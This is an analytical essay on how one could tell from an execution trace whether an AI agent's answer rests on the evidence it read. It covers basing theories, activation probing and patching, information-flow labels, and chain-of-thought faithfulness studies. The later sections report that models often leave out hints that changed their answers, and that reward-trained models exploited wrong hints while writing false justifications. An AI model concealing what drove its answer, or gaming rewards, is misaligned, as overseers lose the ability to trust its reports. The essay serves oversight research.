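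### When a statement comes back from a tool

Suppose the company gives its agent a tool named "incident expert". The agent queries it about the cause of the outage, and the tool returns the answer that Friday's update caused it. The trace records this answer as a tool output, just like the contents of the error log. But the tool is only a second language model that was never given the logs. If it makes up a failure numbered F-320 and the agent repeats the number, the number will pass the identifier check because it appeared in a tool output.

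In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that common agent designs make this mistake easy. They use "warrant" to mean the observations that justify accepting a statement and the rules for inferring the statement from them. Only a new observation or a newly validated rule can strengthen a statement's warrant. Semantic laundering happens when a system treats a weakly warranted statement as strongly warranted after it passes through an interface, such as a tool call, that added no new observation or validated rule.

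To prevent this, they would label each tool by what it does. A database query observes the world, and a program that sorts the results computes something from observations. A language model generates statements, which they say a system should never count as observations.

They also present a theorem, which concludes that circular justification is inevitable under three assumptions:

- The system treats the agent's statements and the tools' outputs as interchangeable statements of the same type.
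- It accepts tool outputs as observations, whatever kind of tool produced them.
- It decides whether to assert a statement, assert it with conditions or refuse to assert it, and statements generated by a language model may influence this decision.

In their proof, Romanchuk and Bondar imagine an agent that generates a statement, such as "the update caused the outage", and passes it to an expert tool that wraps a second model. The tool returns another statement, such as "that is correct", which the system accepts as an observation and uses to decide how firmly to assert the first. Both statements are of the same type and come from the same kind of process. They conclude that such statements help to establish their own status.

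The conclusion doesn't follow from the assumptions as they stand, because none of them requires the agent to have a tool that wraps a language model. An agent whose only tools are databases could satisfy all three, and the first step of the proof would fail for that agent. Romanchuk and Bondar recognise that only tools that generate statements cause the problem, but they don't list having such a tool as an assumption. And if generated statements only *may* influence the decision, the proof shows at most that circular justification can happen.

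The example also probably isn't circular. A second doctor's opinion comes from the same kind of process as the first doctor's, but it can still be useful, especially if she examined the patient herself. The example would be circular if the expert tool merely repeated what the agent had told it, but producing the same type of statement as the agent doesn't make it circular.

Romanchuk and Bondar hold that a better model wouldn't help, because even an ideal one produces statements, not observations. But their argument depends on their definition of a validated rule, which excludes the random generation that language models use. If the company had tested the incident expert on 1,000 past outages and found that it was right in 950 of them, the company would have some reason to believe its conclusion about this one.

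These objections don't refute the weaker conclusion that a system which records every tool output as an observation can't distinguish a reading of the logs from a guess about them. This matters in practice only if real systems are built this way. Romanchuk and Bondar say that their assumptions match the dominant design, and illustrate this with simplified code. The original ReAct agent only partly fits these assumptions. It treated everything Wikipedia returned as an observation, but none of its tools called a second model.

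*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer match, software built to help people understand traces. For each requirement of a task, it reports whether the agent acted as if the matter were settled and what evidence the trace contains. It counts the agent's reflections as internal evidence and tool outputs as external evidence. This breaks the theorem's assumption that the agent's statements and the tools' outputs are interchangeable. But the incident expert's reply would still count as external evidence because it came from a tool, so laundering can evidently happen even when not all three assumptions hold.

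Most agents also have no separate procedure that decides how firmly to assert a statement. The model reads the tool's output and answers, so its answer depends on how much it defers to the tool. Wang and Vemuri tested this in *When the Tool Decides* (2026), using a tool that predicts a research paper's subject from a network of citations. The tool was often wrong, and it offered a separate warning score for doubtful cases. Agents running on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the tool's prediction as their answer between 97.6 and 99.2 per cent of the time. In 83 per cent of cases, they made a single call to get the prediction and never requested the warning score.

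The instructions told the agents to consult the tools, which explains why they called them but not why they accepted the results so readily. It's unclear how far this deference extends to stronger models. Among the models that could use the tool, the larger ones deferred more, with average agreement rising from 60 per cent for the model with 1.5 billion parameters to 98 per cent for the one with 7 billion.

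Unlike agent B's answer, these answers did rest on something the agent read during the run. If the company's agent deferred to the incident expert in the same way, its answer would rest on the expert's reply, but this would not connect the answer to the logs. To find out whether the reply could rest on the logs, the company would need a record of what the expert model received. If the logs' contents never reached that model by any route, its reply can't rest on them, for the same reason that agent D's answer couldn't.

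## If resting on evidence means being caused by it, what could a trace show?

On the causal account, agent A's answer rests on the logs because their contents caused it, and agent B's doesn't because something else caused it. One argument for this account is that people usually have more reasons than they act on. In *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons*, Blake-Turner lists several reasons to bring an umbrella: it is raining, the umbrella goes with his outfit, and it makes a decent walking stick. He brings it because of the outfit. Since he had the other reasons too, something else must make the outfit the one he acted on. A causal theorist would say that this reason led him to bring the umbrella.

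Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, argues that the reasons for which we believe something are causes of our belief. If we learned that an eyewitness's testimony had made no difference to whether a juror believed the defendant guilty, or to how strongly, we would conclude that the testimony was not the juror's reason. Causes make a difference to their effects, so causation would explain why reasons make a difference to beliefs. But a reason can also cause a belief in the wrong way, and causal theorists have found it hard to say what the right way is.

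### Sustaining causes and spilled tea

*Recent Work On The Basing Relation* (Korcz, 1997) quotes a short causal definition that the philosopher Moser gave in 1989. On this definition, a belief rests on a reason if the person keeps the belief because they accept the reason and associate it with the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a sustaining cause to a rope that holds up a hanging plant. The cause doesn't have to have produced the belief. An agent might start by guessing that the update was to blame, and its answer could still rest on the error log if the log now keeps the agent from dropping the guess.

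In Moser's sense, a person associates a reason with a belief only if they have at some time been directly aware that the reason supports it. Korcz thinks this requirement is too strict. He imagines a bar that shows its customers subliminal messages that it sells hot pretzels. A customer who reliably responds to such messages might know that the bar sells pretzels without ever having been aware of the reason. Without the awareness condition, the definition would be easier to apply to an agent, but it would be worse at distinguishing good causal routes from bad ones.

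Moser also requires that the sustaining happen "in a nondeviant manner". An example from Plantinga shows why. A man suddenly sees Sylvia and believes that he sees her. This belief rattles him, so he drops his tea, scalds his leg, and then believes that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia helped to cause his belief about his leg, but it isn't his evidence that his leg hurts. Philosophers call such a route a deviant causal chain. McCain (2011) points out in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation* that adding the word "nondeviant" to a definition acknowledges the problem without solving it.

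### A deviant chain in an agent

Something similar could happen when an agent reads a log. Suppose the company tells a fifth agent, E, to answer "unknown" if the logs don't settle the matter. E can't interpret the error log's time format, so it learns nothing from the entries. But the log is so long that the software drops the oldest text in the run to make room for it, including that instruction. Without the instruction, E falls back on blaming the most recent update and answers yes.

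The log caused this answer. If it had been only a page long, E would have kept its instruction and answered "unknown". The log also contains good evidence for yes, since it shows the first failures a few minutes after the update. But E's answer doesn't rest on that evidence, because an equally long list of printer faults would have had the same effect. An experiment that removed the log would change E's answer, and could mislead the company into thinking that E had used the evidence.

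The wording of a log could also have this effect on its own. Suppose every log entry has the label "CRITICAL", and this word makes the model more likely to agree that whatever the user mentions is at fault. The agent would then answer yes because of the log, but not because of anything the log records about the outage.

In both cases, the agent takes the same actions as agent A and gives the same answer. If the trace includes the exact text the software sent to the model at each step, a careful reader could notice that E's instruction had disappeared, but could not see the effect of the word "CRITICAL" in the same way.

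### Testing for causes by intervention

McCain tries to exclude deviant chains with a more precise account of causation, which he takes from the philosopher Woodward. On this account, an intervention on a factor sets its value and can affect the outcome only through that factor. Roughly, one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second in a regular way, at least in some circumstances.

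McCain uses a fire to illustrate two kinds of cause. Someone plants an incendiary device in a room full of oxygen, but the device malfunctions. A short circuit then produces a spark, which starts a fire. The device is a *direct cause* of the fire in McCain's technical sense, because without the spark, there would have been a fire if and only if the device worked. It isn't an *actual cause*, because the spark would have started the fire whether or not the device worked. The short circuit is an actual cause but not a direct one, since it affects the fire only by producing the spark.

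He then proposes three conditions for a belief to rest on a set of reasons:

- Each reason is a direct cause of the belief. Some change to the reason would change the belief while the other factors stay fixed at some setting.
- Each reason is an actual cause of the belief. Changing the reason from what it actually is would change the belief, while the other causes stay at settings that would not have changed the belief by themselves.
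- The reasons are sufficient together. If an intervention removed every other direct cause of the belief and left the reasons in place, the person would still hold the belief.

To apply these conditions to agents, we can replace the belief with the answer and the reasons with what the logs report. Let $L$ be 1 if the logs show that the failures began just after the update, and 0 if they don't. Let $H$ be 1 if the agent has a habit of blaming the latest update, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $Y$ be 1 if the agent answers yes. In the simplest version of the example:

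$$\text{Agent A: } Y = L \qquad\qquad \text{Agent B: } Y = H$$

Agent A meets all three conditions, because changing $L$ changes its answer and it needs no habit to answer yes from the logs. Agent B meets none of them, because changing $L$ never changes its answer, whether or not it has the habit, and without the habit it would not answer yes even given the logs.

The result for agent B changes if, without its habit, it would read the logs properly and answer yes because of them. Then $Y = \max(L, H)$, and the logs and the habit are each sufficient for a yes. This version of B meets all three conditions, even though its habit would have made it answer yes whatever the logs contained. McCain accepts the same result for Sally, who has good reasons for a belief but would hold it anyway out of wishful thinking. Whether B's answer rests on the logs may therefore depend on what B would do without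 a habit that does not appear in its trace.

If "every other direct cause" in the third condition included all the numbers that training set in a model, every agent would fail it, because no agent could answer with those numbers removed. McCain says the purpose of an inquiry determines which factors to include. For people, he mostly includes mental states, along with influences such as wishful thinking. For agents, the nearest equivalents are specific habits, instructions and messages.

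The trace shows the order of events and that the evidence reached the agent. Both matter, because a log that arrives after the answer, or never arrives, can't have caused it. But a causal claim is about how $Y$ would change if $L$ changed, and the trace records only one value of each. Those values, $L = 1$ and $Y = 1$, fit $Y = L$, $Y = H$ and $Y = \max(L, H)$ equally well. A thousand more runs with the same logs and answer would also fit all three.

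McCain's conditions handle the Sylvia case well. The man's belief about Sylvia affects his belief about his leg only through the scald. If we hold the scald fixed, changing what he believes about her makes no difference to whether he thinks his leg hurts, so his belief about her is not a direct cause. The long log likewise affects agent E's answer only through the missing instruction. In the "CRITICAL" case, nothing outside the model comes between the log and the answer, so we have to treat the log's content and its wording as separate factors. The answer would then change if we changed the wording, but not if we changed the reported times. A trace that records only that the agent received the error log doesn't show which of these factors affected the answer.

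The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that McCain deals with deviant chains by not counting chains as basing at all. The drawback is that if Sally infers one belief from her evidence and a second belief from the first, the second doesn't rest on the original evidence. McCain replies that its justification still depends on that evidence, one step at a time. Suppose an agent summarises the error log, the software deletes the log, and the agent answers from the summary. On McCain's conditions, the answer rests on the summary, and the company would have to check separately whether the summary rests on the log.

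### Habits and structuring causes

Turri doubts that directness is enough. He imagines Wilt, who believes that the lettuce has wilted. Because of a random malfunction in his brain, this belief causes him to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games this season, with no other mental state in between. The lettuce is clearly not his reason for the prediction. McCain's three conditions exclude this case only because they concern reasons that support the belief. McCain's general account of basing, which also covers bad reasons, has only the conditions about direct and actual causes, so it would apparently count the lettuce as Wilt's basis.

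On Turri's own account, a person believes something for a reason if the way the reason causes the belief manifests one of the person's cognitive traits. These traits are habits of forming beliefs, such as trusting what others say or reasoning in certain patterns. Turri explains "manifests" with two cups of water in a microwave oven. In one case, microwaves boil the water. In the other, they set fire to a badly insulated wire, and the fire boils the water. The water boils because of the oven's power both times, but only the first case manifests its power to boil water. Similarly, the man who sees Sylvia has no habit of taking her presence as a sign that his leg hurts.

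Ye offers a counterexample in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*. Joe always runs when he thinks he is late for class, and whenever he runs, he believes that he is running. So he has a stable habit of believing that he is running whenever he believes that he is late, but his lateness is not his reason for believing that he is running. Ye concludes that whether a causal chain is deviant depends on why the causing happens, not on the path it takes.

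Ye therefore also requires that the reason cause the belief because the person believes that the reason supports it. She explains this with the difference between triggering and structuring causes. Pressing a mouse button triggers a movement of the cursor. The engineers who built the computer are a structuring cause, since they made the button move the cursor when pressed. For Ye, a person's belief about what the evidence supports is also a structuring cause.

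She thinks it isn't enough for the evidence and the belief about support to both help cause the conclusion. Someone might think that the room is hot and that this supports the claim that they are sweating. These thoughts might excite them so much that they start to sweat, notice it, and believe that they are sweating. Both thoughts helped cause the belief, but by a deviant route.

Turri and Ye might disagree about the agent that reacts to the word "CRITICAL". Turri counts bad habits of reasoning as cognitive traits, so if the agent's reaction is a stable habit, its answer might rest on the log's alarming wording, though not on the times of the failures. For Ye, the answer would rest on the wording only if the agent took the wording to support it. A trace of one run doesn't record the agent's standing habits or how training produced them. Blake-Turner also warns that Turri's kind of solution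 may be circular, because we may need to know which causal chains are deviant before we can tell a belief that manifests a habit from one that merely accords with it.

### Following data through a program

Engineers can follow influences through ordinary software by data-flow tracking. Each piece of data carries a label that lists its sources, and when the program computes something new, the result gets the labels of whatever went into it. If a step computes $y$ from the values $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a simplified version of the rule is:

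$$\lambda(y) = \lambda(x_1) \cup \dots \cup \lambda(x_n) \cup \lambda(c)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the label, $\cup$ combines the lists, and $c$ is the condition that led the program to take this step. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that protects agents from attack and uses a rule of this kind for ordinary program steps.

Suppose the company writes a small program that reads the time of the update from the change log and the time of the first failure from the error log. It prints "yes" if the failure came zero to ten minutes after the update. The label on "yes" lists both logs, even though the word comes from neither, because the program used both to decide whether to print it. The label doesn't list the hosting provider's status page, which the program never used. Anyone can read the code to see how the logs affected the answer.

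Even in an ordinary program, a value's label lists the sources that may have influenced it, whether or not they did. If a step multiplies a number from a log by zero, the result is zero whatever the log contains, but it still gets the log's label.

Tracking is much less informative for a language model. Each token (a word or part of a word) that the model produces can depend on every token before it, and the model's code doesn't show which of them matter. *SPA* therefore gives the model's output the combined labels of all its inputs. The answers from agents A and B would both carry the labels of the question, the instructions, the change log and the error log.

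This caution makes sense for security, because it prevents an attacker's text from becoming trusted just by passing through a model. But it doesn't help a company learn which log its agent used, since the label only repeats the list of what the agent received. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result "label explosion", in which every piece of data eventually has every label. As one remedy, it suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source.

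*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a different remedy, developed by Siddiqui and colleagues. They identify the messages that influenced a response, then have the model respond again with only those messages. The company could use this method to get a new answer from the question and the error log alone, and that answer could not depend on the change log's contents. But agent B would still say yes. The method can rule out some possible sources without showing that the remaining ones made a difference.

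The company also cannot rely on finding text that the answer shares with a log. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes explicit influence, where pieces of a source reappear in the output, from implicit influence, where the source controls the agent's decision without reappearing. Agent A's bare "yes" shares no text with the logs that caused it. If agent B added "see entry F-318" to its answer, that text would come from the error log, but the log would still not have influenced the "yes". Under the paper's definition, a label should pass from a source to an output only if the source's content "causally contributes" to the output. To apply this definition, the company would already need a way to find out what caused the answer.

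### Reading the model's internal computation

If the trace also contained every number the model computed during the run, it would cover the step between reading the log and giving the answer, which ordinary traces leave out. Researchers can study these numbers by just reading them or by changing them to see what happens.

Attention weights are among the easiest of these numbers to read. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and attention is the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. For token $i$, it computes a weighted sum:

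$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the information available from token $j$, and the weights $a_{ij}$ are positive numbers that add up to 1. Even if the answer puts a large weight on the error log, the log may not have mattered.

But a token with a large weight can contribute nothing. Suppose each $v_j$ is a single number. A log token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0 contributes 0, while a token from the question with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 contributes 0.5. Later layers can also discard what an earlier one passed on. A small weight on the log can mislead too, because an earlier layer may have copied information from the log into a later token that the answer draws on instead. Attention weights describe one step of the computation, but they don't show what the answer would have been if the log had been different.

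Researchers can also try to decode an answer from a model's activations before the model writes it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions. They trained a classifier, or probe, to predict a model's final answer from its activations over the reasoning so far. They also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the written reasoning up to the same point and judge whether it already indicated an answer.

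On the recall questions, the probe could often identify the final answer long before Gemini could. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe was at least 90 per cent confident in the model's answer throughout the reasoning. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change.

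The probe and Gemini improved at more similar rates on the harder science questions than on the recall questions. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference in how quickly the two became more accurate as the reasoning went on, so a value near 0 means that they improved at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

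The company could train a similar probe on its agent and read it before and after the agent opened each log. If the probe's confidence in a yes were already 95 per cent before the agent opened any logs, the logs probably didn't produce the answer. But this would not distinguish agent B from agent C, even though C would have changed its answer if the logs had shown failures on Thursday. If the probe's confidence rose from 50 to 95 per cent as the agent read the entry recording the first failure, that entry would look like the cause. But the entry also contains the word "CRITICAL", and the probe would not show which part of the entry had the effect.

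A probe also can't show that a model uses a piece of information, because the probe tests only whether the model's internal states represent that information (*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026).

A probe's result also depends on when it is applied. *Why2Speak* examined a model that reasoned about whether to intervene in a conversation. A probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end. This suggests that the model settled on its decision late, but *Why2Speak* cautions that activations from after the reasoning may contain information copied from the text the model has just written. A probe that succeeds at that point may only be detecting the model's written explanation.

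### Changing the model's internal computation

To show that an internal state causes an answer, researchers have to change the state. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible. They recorded each model's activations just before it began to reason. For each task, they averaged the activations separately for questions the model went on to answer yes and those it went on to answer no, then subtracted the no average from the yes average. The difference, $w$, is a direction that points from no towards yes.

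The alignment between a new question's activations and $w$ predicted the model's later answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. The exception was a logic task, where AUROC ranged from 0.688 to 0.878. Written reasoning also improved accuracy most on that task, so the models probably worked out more of those answers as they wrote.

The researchers then added a multiple of $w$ to the activations while the model was reasoning:

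$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha w$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards yes and a negative one towards no. This often reversed the answer. In one case, a model supported its new answer with the claim that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball.

Any large disturbance might change answers by confusing the model, and a model guessing at random between two options will change about half of its answers. So Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations equally far in random directions at right angles to $w$. These pushes changed up to about half of the answers, but pushing along $w$ always changed more. When they repeated the test on a model trained to reason at length, neither kind of push changed many answers.

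Esakkiraja and colleagues used a similar control when they reversed models' decisions about whether to call a tool. In one setting, their strongest pushes reversed only 11% of decisions, but pushes along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none in any setting.

These controls are good evidence that the researchers found something that influences the decision. But a push can take activations beyond their normal values, and Cox and colleagues found that strong pushes left more responses without a readable answer. In McCain's terms, a state that can change the answer under an extreme push may not have been an actual cause of the answer in an ordinary run. Neither study traced the state back to a piece of evidence, so even a successful push wouldn't show that the company's agent got the state from the error log.

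Activation patching can make that connection using activations from real runs. The company would run the agent once with the real logs and once with an error log that puts the first failure on Thursday. It would then repeat the Thursday run, but replace the activations at one place in the model with those from the first run. If this changed the answer from no to yes, the activations at that place must carry information from the log that affects the answer. The company could try different places to work out which entries matter and which layers carry their effect.

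With agent B, patching would have nothing to restore, because the agent would answer yes in both runs. Changing the log would be enough to show this, without looking inside the model. Patching mainly shows where an effect occurs after an experiment on the evidence has already found it. Unlike attention weights and probes, patching tests for causation. But it requires new runs and the ability to alter the model's activations, so it goes well beyond reading a trace.

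### Why a located cause may still be a deviant one

Suppose patching traces an agent's "yes" to the error log's first failure, "Friday 18:04". That cause is in the right place, but the agent may answer yes whenever the log contains the word "Friday", because the question is about Friday's update. It would then blame the update even if the failures had begun on Friday morning, hours before the update went live.

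The company could test this by changing only the hour. If the answer changed as it should, that would rule out the shortcut, but the agent might still be using another one, such as blaming the update for any failure in the evening. Each further intervention can rule out a shortcut that somebody has thought of. A complete record of the model's activations would help researchers find others, but they would still have to interpret it.

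The philosophers would also disagree about what to exclude. McCain considers a case in which Sally's reasons cause her belief by a strange route through her brain. He thinks her belief still rests on them, because only the relation between her mental states matters. On this view, an odd path through a model's layers would make no difference as long as what the log records is a direct and actual cause of the answer. For Turri, matching the word "Friday" might be a bad habit of reasoning. The answer would then rest on the log entry, but the agent would be using the entry badly, as Miss Improper does with her tea leaves. On Ye's account, the company would also have to find out whether the agent took the entry to support its answer.

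## Do the agent's stated reasons settle what its conclusion rests on?

Doxastic accounts keep something like Ye's requirement that the believer take the reason to support the belief, but they don't require the reason to cause the belief.

Suppose agents A and B both write this before answering yes: "The first failure came four minutes after the update went live, which is good evidence that the update caused the outage." If each agent believes this, a doxastic account implies that both answers rest on the log. But B would have blamed the update whatever the log contained, so the account seems wrong about B. The philosopher Lehrer devised an example in which a similar result is supposed to be correct.

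### The superstitious lawyer

Someone has committed eight murders. All the available evidence indicates that a lawyer's client committed the first seven, and everyone believes he also committed the eighth. The lawyer has absolute, superstitious faith in fortune-telling cards, and he comes to believe that his client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that shows the client is innocent of that murder. He recognises that the reasoning is correct. But the murders are so horrible that he badly wants to believe the killer of all eight victims has been found, and the reasoning doesn't convince him enough to overcome this desire. His faith in the cards does overcome it, so the cards alone cause his belief.

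Lehrer thinks the reasoning could still give the lawyer knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how this threatens causal accounts. If the lawyer's belief is justified, it must rest on a good reason, and his only good reason is the complicated line of reasoning. His belief would then rest on that reasoning, even though the reasoning doesn't cause it.

Goldman rejects the first step. When he clearly imagines that the lawyer believes his client is innocent solely because of the cards, it seems wrong to him to say that the lawyer knows this, or is even justified in believing it. Audi adds that if the cards had pointed the other way, the lawyer would have believed his client was guilty, despite having the same evidence.

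Korcz replies that we can change the example so that the cards are completely reliable and the lawyer knows this. Audi's objection then no longer applies, because the lawyer isn't right by luck. But the cards are now a good reason too, so the lawyer's belief could be justified without resting on the complicated reasoning. Korcz suggests that the reasoning would make the belief better justified. A causal theorist can answer that the reasoning is only another good reason that the lawyer isn't using.

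The dispute is about whether the reason for which someone believes something has to help explain why they believe it. Neta holds in *Basing Is Conjuring* that it does. He describes So-Hyun, whose friend Adede points at a dog and calls it a Chinese Crested. So-Hyun doesn't trust Adede's judgement, but the remark makes her look, and she recognises the breed from memory. The remark helps explain her belief, but it isn't the reason for which she holds it. So for Neta, something must help explain a belief to be its basis, but that isn't enough. The lawyer's reasoning doesn't help explain why he believes his client is innocent, so on Neta's view it can't be the basis of that belief.

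Even if Lehrer is right about the lawyer, his kind of basing would be of limited use to the company with the broken website. The company could say that agent B's answer rests on the log because B recognises what the log shows, but B would still answer yes if the log showed that the failures began on Thursday.

### Is taking a reason to be good enough?

Tolliver, who agrees with Lehrer about the lawyer, offers a more exact doxastic account. In the simplified wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief rests on a reason if and only if the person meets three conditions:

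- They hold the belief and accept the reason.
- They believe that the reason is evidence for the belief.
- If they were only now coming to accept the reason, this would make them more confident that the belief is at least as likely as they currently take it to be.

The third condition makes basing one-way. A physics student measures a pendulum's length and calculates how long each swing takes. She knows either figure can be worked out from the other, so she regards each as evidence for the other. But her belief about the swing time rests on her belief about the length, not the other way round. According to Tolliver, this is because learning the length makes her more confident about the swing time, but her figure for the swing time can't make her more confident about the length, since she calculated that figure from the length.

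Leite also gives the person's own assessment a central role. Ye cites him as an exception to the usual view that basing requires causation, because Leite holds that a certain belief about one's reasons is enough for basing. Leite's *Believing One's Reasons Are Good* starts from the fact that people can change their beliefs in response to reasons when they deliberate, which is why we can hold them responsible for what they believe. His paper *What the Basing Relation can Teach Us About the Theory of Justification* links basing to a person's commitments, and so to the activity of justifying beliefs.

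This idea suits one use of an agent's explanation, which is deciding whether to accept its answer. If the agent cites entry F-318 in support of its answer, the company can treat the agent as committed to that reason and check whether the entry supports the answer. This is worth doing even if the entry had no influence, but it doesn't show how the agent reached the answer.

One of three common objections to doxastic accounts involves Ezekiel, who belongs to a cult and believes whatever its leader, Exidor, tells him. Exidor tells him that Ezekiel's belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and Ezekiel accepts this. It would be very odd if all his other beliefs, including those about the weather, now rested on it. An agent could be in a similar position if told in its instructions that the logs are good evidence for whatever it concludes. It might repeat this in every explanation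 without having assessed any log.

Another objection is that young children seem to believe things for reasons before they have the concept of evidence. A child may believe it has rained because the street is wet, without any belief about what wet streets are evidence for. Defenders can reply that some simpler awareness of the connection is enough. Language models raise almost the opposite worry, because they use the vocabulary of evidence fluently but may not be expressing an assessment when they do.

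Finally, people may have reasons they are unaware of, like Korcz's customer, who was led by subliminal messages to believe that a bar sells pretzels. If so, a list of the reasons someone recognises can leave out some of the reasons they actually hold a belief, and an agent's explanation could do the same.

### Combining causes and assessments

In his doctoral dissertation, Korcz developed a causal-doxastic theory on which a belief can rest on a reason in either of two ways. The reason can cause or sustain the belief in an appropriate way, as long as the person hasn't since rejected the reason as bad. Or the person can recognise the reason as a good one for the belief. In the second case, the recognition must come from the reason and the belief, and the person must not also hold a contrary view of the reason.

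This handles the case of Ezekiel, because he got his view that God supports all his other beliefs from Exidor, not from those beliefs. It also lets the lawyer's belief count as resting on the complicated reasoning, because he recognised the reasoning's force by working through it.

Critics call the theory ad hoc. They expect basing to be a single relation, so accepting either causes or assessments looks to them like joining two theories to avoid the counterexamples to each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a possible reply. It suggests that a belief rests on a reason when the person has taken proper account of that reason, either because the evidence directly causes the belief or because the person reflects on the evidence and judges its force. This explains why reflection should matter to basing, but it is less convincing about the lawyer, whose belief came from the cards and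 did not change when he reflected on the evidence.

Suppose agent B read the time of the first failure and judged it good evidence, but answered yes out of habit. On Korcz's theory, its answer could still rest on the log. But if B would have written the same assessment about a list of printer faults, the assessment didn't come from the log in the required way. So the company would still have to find out what caused the assessment, though not what caused the answer.

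### What the written reason has to express

A trace has a better chance of showing what a conclusion rests on under doxastic accounts than under the other accounts. A trace of one run can record the agent's assessment of the logs it read, though not what it would have answered with different logs. If that assessment were enough for basing, a single trace might settle whether the conclusion rests on the logs.

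An agent's statement that a log is good evidence doesn't by itself show that the agent weighed the log. People can write "this is good evidence" because a form requires it, because they are copying a colleague, or because they want to sound careful. An agent may write it because similar reports in its training data contained such sentences, or because a tool such as the Epistemic Agent won't run a command without a stated reason.

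We can look for signs of an assessment without deciding whether agents have beliefs. An agent that has assessed the log should describe irrelevant entries differently from relevant ones. If it learns that somebody forged the log, it should stop calling the log good evidence. A trace may happen to contain one of these signs, for example if the agent dismisses a printer fault before turning to the website failures. But a single approving sentence gives little indication of what the agent would have written about other entries.

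Bondy mentions another kind of account, based on what people would say to defend their beliefs if someone asked. An auditor can easily ask an agent for its reasons, but the agent may compose a new explanation in response. People do this too. Chacón Sartori cites work by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, whose subjects gave plausible reasons for preferring one item to another, but those reasons did not reflect how they had chosen.

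### Do models mention what changed their answers?

Researchers can test a model's explanation when they know what changed its answer. In a common test, they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. They call reasoning "faithful" if it accurately describes what influenced the answer.

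Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 in this way in 2025. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system, and then gave the answer. Averaged across the types of hint, Claude mentioned a hint it had used 25 per cent of the time, and R1 39 per cent. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

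Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing the wrong answers the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most settings they mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. They often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 models whose developers had published their trained parameters, using 498 questions, six types of hint and 41,832 runs. Models acknowledged between 39.7 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that had changed their answers. Across models, the figure was 35.5 per cent for hints suggesting that the model had already given a certain answer and 53.9 per cent for hints appealing to the user's opinion.

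Which text the trace keeps also matters. These models write private reasoning before the answer that the user sees. When Young searched for words related to the hint, he found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the private reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the visible answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two texts in 10,506 cases from the same experiment. They diverged in 55.4 per cent of cases, with rates ranging from 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash. The rate was 92.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model with the best overall score in *Lie to Me*. A company that kept only this model's visible answers would lose most of the acknowledgements. With many newer models, users see only a summary of the reasoning, which creates a similar problem.

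These percentages are not very precise. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* counted a hint as influential whenever the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, even though the model might have given some of those answers without it. The percentages also depend on the method used to judge acknowledgements. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three methods to the same cases and obtained rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance.

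An omission doesn't always mean that the rest of the explanation is false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a hint can shape a model's reasoning even when the model doesn't mention it. Its evidence is how often at least one of several repeated runs mentions the hint. As the number of runs grew, this rate rose sharply for hints attributed to a professor but barely changed for hints in metadata or marked with black squares. The paper infers that the professor hints shaped the reasoning in every run, although the model didn't always mention them.

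A simpler explanation would fit as well. If each run has an independent probability $p$ of mentioning the hint, the probability that at least one of $k$ runs mentions it is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With ten runs, this is about 89 per cent when $p$ is 0.2 and about 10 per cent when $p$ is 0.01. The curve for 0.2 would rise sharply while the curve for 0.01 stayed fairly flat, even if the hint shaped the reasoning only in the runs that mentioned it. The paper's model judge was also unreliable. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones.

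A model might omit a hint because relying on it looks like cheating, yet readily cite an error log, which it is supposed to use. But Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers which suggests that models may omit helpful influences even more often than harmful ones. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If the same pattern held for logs, agent A might rely on the error log without mentioning it.

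### Does the answer follow the written reasoning?

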